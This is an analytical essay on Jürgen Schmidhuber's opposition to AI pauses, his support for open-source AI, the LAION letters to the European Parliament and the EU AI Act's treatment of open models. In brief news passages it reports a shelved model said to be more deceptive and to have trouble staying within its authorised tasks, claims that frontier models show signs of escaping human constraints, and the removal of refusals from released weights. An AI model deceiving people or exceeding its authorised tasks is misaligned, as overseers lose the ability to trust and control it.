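# Jürgen Schmidhuber on open-source AI, pauses and regulation

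## Who Schmidhuber is, and what open and closed AI mean

Jürgen Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist from Munich who has worked on neural networks since the late 1980s. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many internal connections, and most of today's AI consists of them. In recent years he has also argued publicly about how governments should treat AI. He holds that nobody can stop AI development and nobody should try, that the tools of AI should be open to everyone, and that open models on cheap computers will keep a few companies from controlling it. He argued against stopping in reply to a March 2023 open letter that asked for a pause in training the most powerful models. Later that year he backed two letters asking the European Parliament to protect open-source AI. His argument about cheap computers is older, but he has pressed it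 most since 2024.

His best-known work is long short-term memory, or LSTM, a neural network for sequences such as speech and text. Such a network processes a sentence piece by piece, carrying forward a summary of the earlier pieces. In earlier versions, the learning signal faded as it travelled back through many steps, so the network could not learn that a word at the start of a long sentence mattered at the end. LSTM adds memory cells that hold their contents from one step to the next, with learned gates that control what enters and leaves them. Schmidhuber's student Sepp Hochreiter analysed the fading problem in his 1991 thesis. They published LSTM in a journal in 1997, so any company with programmers and data could build its own, and many did. By 2017, according to a speaker biography from the German conference OMR, networks from Schmidhuber's lab were on more than three billion smartphones,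 in Google's speech recognition and translation, Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa. Language models used LSTM until the late 2010s, when the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, took over because it makes better use of modern chips.

Schmidhuber has been a director of IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland, since 1995. Since 2021 he has also worked in Saudi Arabia, where he directs the AI programme of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST). He still gave both affiliations this September in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026).

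He has a long-running quarrel with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In the interview *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he told 田 (2024) that they had republished his and other people's ideas without credit and should lose the award. LeCun has said that Schmidhuber claims credit he does not deserve. The quarrel matters for policy because Hinton and Bengio became his opponents on the risks of AI, while LeCun became an ally on openness. Davies (2025) reported that Hinton and Bengio both signed a 2025 call to slow the race to superintelligence.

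### His interests

Schmidhuber has a stake in some of the questions he argues about. Saudi money funds KAUST. When 田 asked what drew him there, he answered that Saudi funding benefits the rest of the world, because his group produces "lots of open-source results" that people in China, the USA and elsewhere can use. He named no particular result, so his description is weak evidence about the work.

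The company NNAISENSE is harder to reconcile with Schmidhuber's case for openness. He co-founded it in Lugano in 2014 to build a general-purpose AI, and it earned money from custom work for industries that startup.ch lists as including steel, glass, robotics and renewable energy. Its motto was "AI∀", using the logical symbol for "for all". Schmidhuber spelled it out as "AI For All" in *Governments and companies won't stop the AI race*, an article for the Swiss news site swissinfo. The company later turned to asset management. In October 2025 the German fund manager ACATIS (2025) announced that it had bought all of NNAISENSE, including exclusive rights to its "Large Investing Model", which forecasts market scenarios. NNAISENSE now develops that model for ACATIS alone. A 2026 ICLR conference biography still listed Schmidhuber as the company's chief scientist.

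His newest post is at Sakana AI in Tokyo. The company's *The Next Frontier* (2026) announced on 24 September that he was joining as Chief Scientific Advisor, alongside his existing positions, and would help guide a new laboratory for AI that improves itself. At a symposium in October, where Schmidhuber gave the keynote, the company said it would train its own language models from scratch, starting with a small one planned for spring 2027. Its chief executive, David Ha, argued there that foundation models (large models trained on broad data, on which many applications are built) lose their value faster than almost any other asset in history, and that adding computing power and data is not the only way forward (Sakana AI, 2026). Schmidhuber therefore advises a company that stands to gain if the biggest laboratories lose their lead.

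None of this makes his arguments wrong, and he was making the central ones well before he joined KAUST or Sakana AI. In 2017, for example, he told the consulting firm BCG that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years.

### What he expected of AI before 2023

Schmidhuber says he has been predicting since the 1970s that machines will become much smarter than people. He told 田 that his mother called him crazy, and that his fellow students did too in the 1980s. In interviews in 2017, he explained why this prospect did not frighten him.

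Schmidhuber told BCG that people mostly care about other people because they share goals, which makes both cooperation and rivalry possible. Frogs are likewise interested in frogs, and politicians in politicians. He expects very intelligent machines to be interested mainly in one another. He draws a comparison with humans, who are smarter than ants but have not set out to kill them.

In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he added an earlier stage, in which the machines are fascinated by humans because humans are where they came from. This draws on his research into "artificial curiosity", which means building agents that seek out experiences they can still learn from. Such an agent has a reason to study people only until it understands them. After that, he expected the machines to emigrate to space for its resources, since it has a billion times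 more sunlight than Earth. They would then have very little to do with us.

The argument works best against the scenario Schmidhuber had in mind, the film plot in which machines hate or enslave humanity. It is much weaker against harm by indifference, as he conceded to The Hindu when he said that people have exterminated many species by accident, including some they never knew existed. The argument then depends on the machines leaving before their needs conflict with ours. But they will start out on Earth, where the mines, factories and power stations are, and a large supply of sunlight elsewhere does not by itself show that they would leave the supply on Earth alone.

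He compared machines learning right and wrong to children. We let children explore, punish them when they burn ants with a lens, and hope that they take on our values. He admitted that nobody can prove or predict that they always will, especially if they are smarter than their parents. He took comfort in the fact that engineers can trace which artificial neurons influenced which others after an accident, something no one can do with a human brain. But tracing is a weak form of control because it comes after the damage, and researchers still find it hard in networks with billions of connections.

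He weighed these risks against very large benefits. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he called AI "the ultimate science", because whoever builds a real one can use it to work on all the other problems. He was also relaxed about jobs, pointing out that Japan, Germany and South Korea had many robots and low unemployment. BCG also asked him whether the world could or should slow down. He explained why he was not afraid but did not answer that part of the question.

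### Degrees of openness

A trained AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers by running the program over enormous amounts of data, and it accounts for most of the expense. How open a model is depends on whether its makers release the program, the weights, the data, or some combination of them.

The owner of a closed model releases none of these. OpenAI's GPT models, which run ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Claude models are closed. The weights stay on computers the owner controls, and outsiders send in questions and get back answers. They can build products on the service and probe it from outside, but they cannot look at the model's internals or keep an old version running once the owner retires it. This control also lets the owner watch for misuse, shut out a user, or fix a fault for everybody at once.

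The makers of an open-weight model let anyone download its numerical weights, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI does with its Kimi models. Outsiders can then run the model on their own machines, so a hospital, for example, does not have to send patient records to another company. They can also study how the model works inside and train it further for their own purposes. They can even train away its refusals to help with dangerous requests, and the maker cannot recall the copies. Outsiders usually do not get the training data, so they cannot rebuild the model or properly check what went into it. They also need enough computing power to run it. The largest Kimi models have around a trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop.

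Open-source AI in the strict sense includes the training code and the data as well. Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released in 2025, comes close to this standard, as do the Olmo models of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. With such models, an outsider can search the training text for the origin of an odd answer, check whether test questions were in it, or, with a great deal of computing power, retrain the model without some of the data.

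People often call open-weight models "open source", which can obscure important differences between the two. LSTM was open in another sense, because its inventors published the method, and in the 1990s that was most of what another laboratory needed. Today a laboratory can know exactly how a transformer works and still be unable to afford the training run, so arguments about openness now focus on the weights. NNAISENSE's investing model is at the closed end of the scale, since outsiders cannot even pay to use it.

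### Rules for models and rules for uses

Lawmakers who want to prevent harm from AI can regulate how models are made or how they are used. Rules about making models apply to anyone who trains or publishes one, whatever people later do with it. Examples would be compulsory safety tests before release and the pause proposed in the March 2023 letter. Rules about use apply to anyone who uses AI for a particular purpose, such as diagnosing patients or sorting job applicants. The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of rule.

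The case for regulating uses is that harm mostly depends on purpose. The same language model can write a sales letter or a fraudulent one, and a university group that gives its model away cannot foresee which, let alone pay lawyers to guard against every possibility. The case for regulating models is that the worst users will ignore the rules, and that a few makers are easier to supervise than millions of users. The model itself may also be dangerous if it behaves in ways that neither its maker nor its user intended. Openness intensifies the disagreement because once a model's weights are public, its maker can no longer block a harmful use, as the owner of a closed model can even years after release.

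Schmidhuber leaned towards judging AI by its uses long before the AI Act. When The Hindu asked him in 2017 whether AI needed regulation or whether rules would kill innovation, he said that if self-driving cars turned out to kill far fewer people than human drivers do, lawmakers would make them compulsory. Such a law would be based on results on the road, not on how the network was trained.

Schmidhuber has also supported a firm limit on AI weapons. "In the past, I have signed letters warning about AI weapons," he wrote in his swissinfo article, without naming the letters. His name appears on the signatory lists of two such letters.

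One is the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), which founders of AI and robotics companies addressed to the convention's member states. Schmidhuber signed with four colleagues from NNAISENSE, and Hinton and Bengio signed too. The signatories asked governments to prevent an arms race and to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", without using the word "ban". Conn (2017), in *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*, described the letter in stronger terms, as a demand to outlaw killer robots.

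The other, the Future of Life Institute's 2018 *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, goes further. It calls for international laws against weapons that select and attack people without human intervention, and its signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. Schmidhuber signed as an individual, and NNAISENSE signed as an organisation.

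An earlier and more famous letter, from 2015, did ask for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. More than 20,000 people signed it, but Schmidhuber is not among the notable signatories that Stop Killer Robots (2015) named, and whether he signed is unconfirmed. The letter warned mainly that such weapons would need no rare materials and would soon be cheap enough for terrorists and dictators. Schmidhuber, by contrast, counts cheapness among the best things about the future of AI.

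The pledge covers development as well as use, but only of machines built for one purpose. A signatory could keep training and publishing image-recognition networks, even though a weapon might one day contain one. To that extent, the pledge is consistent with his later opposition to a pause on training.

It fits less well with his reason for that opposition. In the swissinfo article he argued that a pause would fail because each great power would fear that another was secretly carrying on. Such rivalry is fiercest over weapons, and the pledge's signatories wrote that the world lacked the technical tools and institutions to manage an arms race in them, but they still asked for laws. Schmidhuber mentioned the weapons letters and the pause letter together without explaining why an agreement between rival governments was worth seeking on weapons if it was hopeless on a pause.

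## The 2023 pause letter and his case that AI cannot and should not be stopped

The letter that Schmidhuber was answering, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), appeared on 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include every important developer. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. By early May, 27,565 people had signed, among them Bengio, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell.

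The signatories wanted developers to spend the six months writing shared safety rules with outside experts, so that any system following the rules would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They did not ask for an end to AI research, and work on making existing systems more accurate and easier to understand could continue. They also asked governments to create new regulators and track large concentrations of computing power.

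Schmidhuber replied in his swissinfo article and in a Guardian interview published in May 2023. He claimed that nobody can stop AI development and that nobody should, and the two claims need different evidence.

### Why he thinks nobody can stop it

In the swissinfo article Schmidhuber predicted that the letter would have no significant impact, because many researchers, companies and governments would ignore it. He complained that the signatories kept writing "we" and "us", when there is no "we" that everyone can identify with. Ten people asked what is good, he argued, will give ten opinions, some of them incompatible. Governments disagree in the same way, so he did not expect them to impose a moratorium either. Each great power would reason that if it stopped, a rival would carry on, perhaps in secret, and gain an advantage. He also wanted Switzerland to stay at the forefront of research,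 and wrote that a moratorium "would only hurt its competitiveness".

He had held a harsher version of the argument about values for years. In the 2011 *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he expected AIs with many conflicting goals. He said survivors would decide in hindsight which values had been good, "since only survivors promote their values".

His point that there is no "we" proves less than he suggests. Governments can agree to avoid an outcome they all dislike without agreeing about what is good. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting their nuclear weapons despite deep disagreements. His point about secret racing is stronger, because it applies even if every government would prefer a pause.

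A simple game shows why. Schmidhuber did not put his argument this way, and the numbers are invented. Two powers, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first in each pair.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing too and 4 by racing, so it races. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing, so it still races. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 from a joint pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the real payoffs are like these, Schmidhuber is right, and open letters will not help.

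But suppose other countries can catch a power that races alone and punish it, perhaps by cutting off its supply of chips, lowering its payoff by 2. Racing alone now brings 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 from pausing together. If each power expects the other to pause, neither has a reason to cheat. Racing together is also stable, because a power that pauses while the other races still gets only 1. The outcome depends on what each power expects the other to do.

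In practice inspectors will miss some violations. If they catch a cheat with probability *p*, racing alone brings 4 − 2*p* on average, so pausing is better only if *p* is above one half. The required *p* is higher if A doubts that B will pause. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B will pause. Pausing then brings A 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Racing brings (4 − 2*p*)*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 2*q* − 2*pq*. Pausing is better only if *p* times *q* is more than one half. With a 70% chance of detection and 70% confidence that B will pause, the product is 0.49, so A races.

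The result in the table also depends on the powers believing that the race is worth winning. If A believes that a race could end with AI that nobody controls, it may prefer a shared pause to racing alone, even without inspectors. Many signatories of the pause letter feared something like this, but Schmidhuber does not. So his claim that nobody can stop AI depends partly on his claim that it is not dangerous enough to be worth stopping.

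In 2023 there was very little detection of AI training runs. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, outsiders had to take his word for it. Still, a frontier training run is hard to hide completely, because it needs many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are computing.

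The signatories also pointed to technologies that societies have held back before, including human cloning and changes to human genes that children would inherit. These examples show that restraint is possible and can survive a breach. After a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sent him to prison. But in terms of the game, the reward for racing alone was small, because no army needs cloned humans and nobody was about to make billions from them.

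Schmidhuber tends to treat the question as whether advanced AI will ever arrive. In 2024 he told 田 that there would be enormous commercial pressure to build machines that can copy and improve themselves, because their owners would become very rich. In a July 2026 podcast, transcribed in StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), he predicted that AI vastly more powerful than his own brain "is going to occur anyway". He did not discuss pauses or regulation in that conversation. Even if he is right about the long run, that does not show that delaying the largest training runs by six months was impossible in 2023.

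His opponents accepted part of his argument. The physicist Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) in September that he had never expected it to stop the companies. He said that many of their leaders privately wanted a pause but that competition had trapped them in a "race to the bottom", and that "no company can pause alone". Bengio had been just as modest when the letter came out, which suggests that Tegmark was not simply lowering his expectations after the fact. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio called the hope of persuading the technology companies slim but thought the public discussion worth having.

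Both men thought governments should step in because of the race. Bengio suspected that many people inside the companies would welcome regulation, since the less cautious firms had gained an advantage after ChatGPT. Tegmark expected a pause to follow automatically once governments agreed on safety standards, because companies could not release or build on models that failed to meet them. This is a good answer to the race between companies in one country, because their shared government can punish cheats, but it helps less with rival governments, which have no shared authority over them.

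Bengio argued that a global agreement on AI was possible because "we succeeded in regulating nuclear weapons on a global scale." That is too optimistic. Treaties limited the number of weapons and slowed their spread, but several more countries built them anyway. Missiles are also easier to count than training runs. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War arms treaties.

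### Why he thinks nobody should stop it

Schmidhuber told the Guardian in May 2023 that "95% of all cases" of AI research are about making human lives longer, healthier and easier. He gave no source for the figure, which is probably best read as "nearly all". That claim is plausible, since most people who work on AI are trying to read scans, translate documents or sell products.

But a count of cases leaves out how much each one matters. Suppose 95 projects each do good of size 1, and the other 5 each do harm of size 20. The benefits add up to 95 and the harms to 100, so the world is worse off, even though 95% of the projects were beneficial. If each harm were of size 10, the harms would add up to only 50, and the world would be better off. We can't tell from the 95% figure alone which of these is closer to the truth. Bengio proposed weighing each risk by its magnitude and estimated probability,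 which is the right method, although nobody had good numbers for it in 2023.

Schmidhuber's 95% figure also covers all AI research, while the signatories wanted to pause only the largest new models, so most of the work he counted could have continued. Bengio wanted more public money for AI in health and climate research, which he thought much less open to misuse than general systems like GPT-4. Schmidhuber could fairly reply that general models have since proved useful in medicine and science too, so delaying them means losing real benefits. A six-month pause, though, would mean losing six months of those benefits.

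Asked about the harmful 5%, Schmidhuber told the Guardian that bad actors can use the tools that improve lives, but that others can use the same tools against them. A recent test came in October 2026, when the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). Five days after the release, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK,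 *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

The episode went roughly as Schmidhuber would have predicted. AI helped the defenders find the security holes, and they fixed them before anyone did widespread damage. But they were lucky that the people who looked first were honest. If criminals had run the same audits a month earlier, much of the web would have been open to them. Software is also unusually easy to defend, because a maintainer can send a fix around the world in hours, which nobody can do for a new human virus.

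His argument about bad actors also leaves out the signatories' worry about systems that their makers cannot "understand, predict, or reliably control". Such a system can do harm even when nobody involved has bad intentions. Another AI can help contain the system only if people have good reason to trust that AI.

Schmidhuber has often said that people should be much more afraid of hydrogen bombs than of AI. In 2024 田 asked him whether AI could pose threats comparable to nuclear weapons. He agreed that armies can use AI as a weapon, and mentioned the cheap drones of recent wars. But he said that AI "does not pose new existential threats" at present. A hydrogen bomb on a rocket can destroy a large city within seconds without any AI.

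This ranking of dangers was reasonable in 2024, but it is a weaker reason to carry on training. One great danger does not make it wise to add another, and the signatories were asking about the systems that would come after GPT-4, which Schmidhuber himself expects eventually to be far more intelligent than people. Hydrogen bombs are also an awkward example for someone who opposes controls, because governments guard the materials, inspect each other's sites and punish countries that build bombs in secret. Few people think the world would be safer if governments stopped doing this.

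田 then raised the most worrying version of the problem, which is that some people believe human-level AI leaves no room for trial and error. Schmidhuber answered that this is like refusing to have any more children because one might become a serial killer or develop extremely dangerous AI. He said people should raise both babies and AIs in a friendly, rational and responsible way, which makes them much more likely to do good.

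The comparison works against anyone who demands certainty. No parent could show that a baby is "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and a society that required it would have no future. But parents know a great deal about how children turn out, because billions of people have raised them. A child who goes badly wrong also grows up among adults of similar strength and intelligence, who can stop him, and he cannot make a million copies of himself. The people Schmidhuber had in mind fear a mistake that nobody could correct afterwards. He did not say why he thinks such a mistake is impossible, or unlikely enough to be worth risking.

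Also, the signatories were asking people to wait until they knew more about raising this kind of child, not to never have one.

### What happened to the idea of a pause

No general pause followed. The Decoder judged that the 2023 letter had no impact on the industry's pace, as Schmidhuber had forecast. Tegmark nevertheless counted the letter a success. He told The Guardian that it had made worrying about AI socially acceptable, and he pointed to hearings in the US Senate and the safety summit that Britain was about to hold.

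Since then many more people have said they would stop if others did. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) asked for a global agreement because it accepted that countries and companies will not give up their competitive advantage alone. At Davos in early 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in, according to Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. In June Anthropic wrote that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but warned against one company stopping by itself, as reported in The Journal's *Anthropic calls for global 'pause' of AI development*. Its main reason for wanting a slowdown was that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).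 Three months later Schmidhuber joined Sakana AI to help guide a laboratory for self-improving AI.

Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally called for a slowdown. Altman and Musk agreed, according to the headline of Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, disagreed, saying "Run as fast as you can," as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

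If these offers are sincere, the leading companies would rather pause together than race alone, so they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, but they lack a reason to trust one another. However, a company can easily promise to stop if all the others do, especially when it expects that they won't.

That month OpenAI took the more expensive step of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Reuters (2026) reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, and The Wall Street Journal wrote that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. So a company can hold a model back even while competing with others, though OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, since customers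 do not want a deceptive assistant. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. This delay to one product fell far short of the halt in training that the signatories had wanted.

Governments have moved a little too. In mid-September Bengio thought they might be close to a turning point on regulation, according to *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (The News International, 2026). Two weeks later several companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The pause letter's signatories had asked for independent auditing, among other things, and the companies have now accepted a form of it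 while they continue training. But all six are American, so the arrangement does not cover Great Power B.

Official Chinese language about the risks of AI has hardened. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Schmidhuber's argument assumes that each great power mainly fears losing to the others. If China's leaders also come to fear the technology itself, an agreement becomes easier to imagine. But the essay doesn't commit them to anything, and China is still trying to catch up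 with the American laboratories.

Nobody has solved the problem of secret racing, which Schmidhuber identified in 2023. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta issued a joint statement about it in July. Fortune (2026) reported that they urged the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools that a slowdown would need, but did not yet ask any company to slow down.

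Such tools could be unpleasant. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin 2026) describes an exchange at a conference in November in which Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training, and the brain-implant entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hodak overstates the surveillance needed for a short pause today, because inspectors would only need to watch a limited number of very large data centres, not personal laptops. His objection will become stronger over time if Schmidhuber is right that computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years. A training run that costs $100 million now would then cost $10 million in 2031 and $1 million in 2036, and inspectors would have to watch far more people to find it.

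## The 2023 letters to the European Parliament and the fear of control by a few companies

Five weeks after the pause letter, Schmidhuber signed a letter with a different aim. Hahn reported in *Top researchers on the AI Act* that LAION, a German non-profit that publishes datasets and models for AI research, sent it to about nine members of the European Parliament on 28 April 2023. A second letter followed in September. LAION wrote both letters and Schmidhuber was one of many supporters, so they show what he was willing to endorse, but not necessarily how he would have put it.

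Parliament was then deciding its position on the draft AI Act. The European Commission had originally aimed its requirements at AI systems with high-risk uses. Member state governments then added "general-purpose AI", and Parliament was adding duties for providers of foundation models. LAION's co-founder Christoph Schuhmann told Hahn that the general-purpose category came from Max Tegmark, the organiser of the pause letter, who had spoken at a parliamentary hearing in March 2022. So some of the people who disagreed about the pause also disagreed about this law.

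### What LAION asked for in April

LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* gives three reasons for protecting open-source AI. Researchers and authorities can inspect an open model and find its risks. Small companies can build on it instead of depending on a few large ones. An organisation with sensitive data can adapt the model without showing that data to a supplier.

A case involving LAION's own data is good evidence for the first reason. Lensa, an app that turns people's photos into glamorous portraits, produced sexualised images of women. It used Stable Diffusion, an open image generator trained on a LAION dataset, so a reporter could search the dataset and find pictures that made such images more likely. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, which LAION and five other organisations signed during the negotiations, describes the case. With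 a closed generator, the reporter could have shown that the images were sexualised but could not have traced the cause. Access to the weights alone would not have been enough either, but LAION's definition of open source in the April letter also included the data and the training code.

The supporters feared that lawmakers would treat every foundation model as high-risk, which could "entrench proprietary gatekeepers", meaning the large firms that sell access to closed models. They asked Parliament to exempt open models, where appropriate, from rules meant for closed services, and to make requirements proportional to risk. They also wanted public supercomputers on which European researchers could study very large models. Hahn reported estimates that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 for several weeks on about 25,000 specialised chips. Schuhmann estimated that such a machine would cost around €2 billion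 and thought Europe should aim for 100,000 chips.

The supporters welcomed the EU's commitment to regulating AI and wrote that "we champion AI oversight". They also wanted the highest-risk systems tested in "a sandbox environment with robust security controls", which means on computers cut off from the outside world. This would regulate the models themselves, however they were later used. LAION did not say what should happen to a model that failed the tests.

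The supporters wanted "broad scientific consensus" to decide which systems were the riskiest. This is hard to reconcile with Schmidhuber's objection to the pause letter, that ten people asked what is good will give ten opinions, although people may agree more easily on what is dangerous.

### Why some rules favour closed models

Part of the problem is cost. Parliament's draft would have made the provider of a foundation model set up a quality management system, involve independent experts and keep documents for ten years. EleutherAI and the other signatories pointed out that a typical volunteer project has no staff for this. EleutherAI itself had been a volunteer group with no legal existence for nearly three years, so it was unclear who would have kept the documents. If complying cost €1 million a year (an invented figure), a company with €1 billion in revenue could easily afford it, but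 a university group would probably give up.

Lawmakers can solve that problem by exempting small projects or paying their costs. Rules that require control over the model after release are harder to deal with. For example, a law could require every provider to monitor how people use its model and stop any misuse, though neither LAION letter mentions such a duty. OpenAI could comply because every question passes through its own computers, but a group that has published its weights cannot see how people use the model after they download it.

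The group could obey this law only by keeping the weights private and offering the model as a service, so a seemingly neutral rule would in practice ban open models. LAION made a related point in April when it wrote that people with "no formal relationship to the original developer" can modify a released model.

However, a rule is not necessarily bad just because open models cannot comply with it. If a model is so dangerous that someone needs to monitor how people use it, that is a reason not to publish its weights. It would be absurd to require the same monitoring for a model that translates recipes. The argument therefore supports the request for rules proportional to risk much better than it supports a general exemption for open models.

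### The September letter

The second letter, which LAION published on 21 September as *Recommendations to the EU Parliament regarding the EU AI Act*, was bolder. In April the supporters had mainly asked Parliament not to make open development impossible. Now they asked for rules that "distinctly" favour open foundation models over closed ones, and wanted regulation to focus primarily on applications. They ended with the broader principle that lawmakers should regulate the use of AI and not "AI Algorithms themselves". They did not repeat the request to test the highest-risk systems in a sandbox.

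Yann LeCun signed this time. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which had given away the weights of its Llama models and stood to gain from rules that favoured open models. David Ha also signed. Schmidhuber now advises Ha's company, Sakana AI.

The supporters suggested that companies publish their foundation models but keep the rights to versions they had adapted for particular industries. This would have suited NNAISENSE, which earned money from custom industrial work and which Schmidhuber listed among his affiliations. It also makes his case for openness easier to reconcile with the company's closed investing model, since he had endorsed open foundation models with room for private products built on them.

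One of the supporters' weaker arguments was that sharing models saves energy because companies do not have to repeat each other's training runs. That is true if companies use the shared model, but a company that wants to beat its rivals will train its own.

They also called open models "inherently safer" than closed ones and compared them to Linux, the open-source operating system, where a large community finds and fixes faults. This does not always work even in ordinary software. Hahn mentioned Log4j, a widely used open-source component in which a very serious security hole went unnoticed for years. Models are also harder to inspect. A programmer can usually explain what software does by reading its source code, but, as EleutherAI and its co-signatories explained, much of what shapes an AI system's behaviour is not apparent from the finished system. The comparison with Linux works best for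 models whose makers also publish the data.

### What the AI Act requires of open models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gave LAION's supporters part of what they wanted. It exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under one of the Act's bans. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide for open-source projects by the law firm Orrick, calls this exemption "surprisingly limited".

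There are separate rules for general-purpose models, which are the Act's version of foundation models. European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, lists four main duties for their providers:

| Duty | Does it apply to open models without systemic risk? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No |
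| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The provider does not have to publish the training data, so the Act's standard is looser in this respect than LAION's definition from April. It is stricter in another, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines allow the exemption only if the provider does not make money from the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. In September 2023 the supporters had recommended "freemium" schemes, in which a company gives away a basic version and charges for a better one. Whether such a company still qualifies depends on what the Commission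 counts as making money.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That would take about a month on 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second. The European Commission estimates that this much training costs tens of millions of euros. It can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

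Providers of these models, open or closed, must notify the Commission and take steps to make them safe, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *Recital 104*, a passage from the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that transparency and an open-source licence are not sufficient reason to exempt such a model from its obligations.

Article 55 comes fairly close to the monitoring duty imagined above. In the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that may come from the models' use, keep track of serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. A company that runs its model as a service can do all of this, but one that has published the weights has to rely on news reports and on users who write in to learn of incidents. It is also hard to see what protecting a model from theft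 would mean when anybody can download it. The Act does not ban such models, but it was plainly written with services in mind.

The threshold could also catch more open projects over time, because it is set in computing operations rather than money. If computing gets cheaper as fast as Schmidhuber expects, a group of universities could eventually afford to train a model that is presumed to be a systemic risk under the Act. The Commission has said that which models fall in this category may change as the technology advances, so it may well raise the threshold before then.

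Companies interviewed for the policy brief *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) were broadly positive about the Act, but those with high-risk systems said they had difficulty getting the compliance information they needed, particularly when they worked with open-source models. The exemption probably contributes to this. A company that makes medical software still has to show that the software is safe, but the developers of the open-source model it is built on do not have to supply the paperwork.

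Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers of models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Linux Foundation Europe welcomed the exemptions in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* but warned developers that they are "not blank cheques".

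Schmidhuber does not seem to have commented publicly on the final Act or on any American AI bill. The Act is less lenient than the proposals in the September letter, since it regulates models as well as uses and does not clearly favour open ones. It is closer to the April letter because it sets lighter duties for ordinary open models and stricter ones for the most powerful.

### Copies that nobody can recall

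The most serious objection to publishing a powerful model's weights is that nobody can take them back, even if people train away the model's refusals. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies still work.

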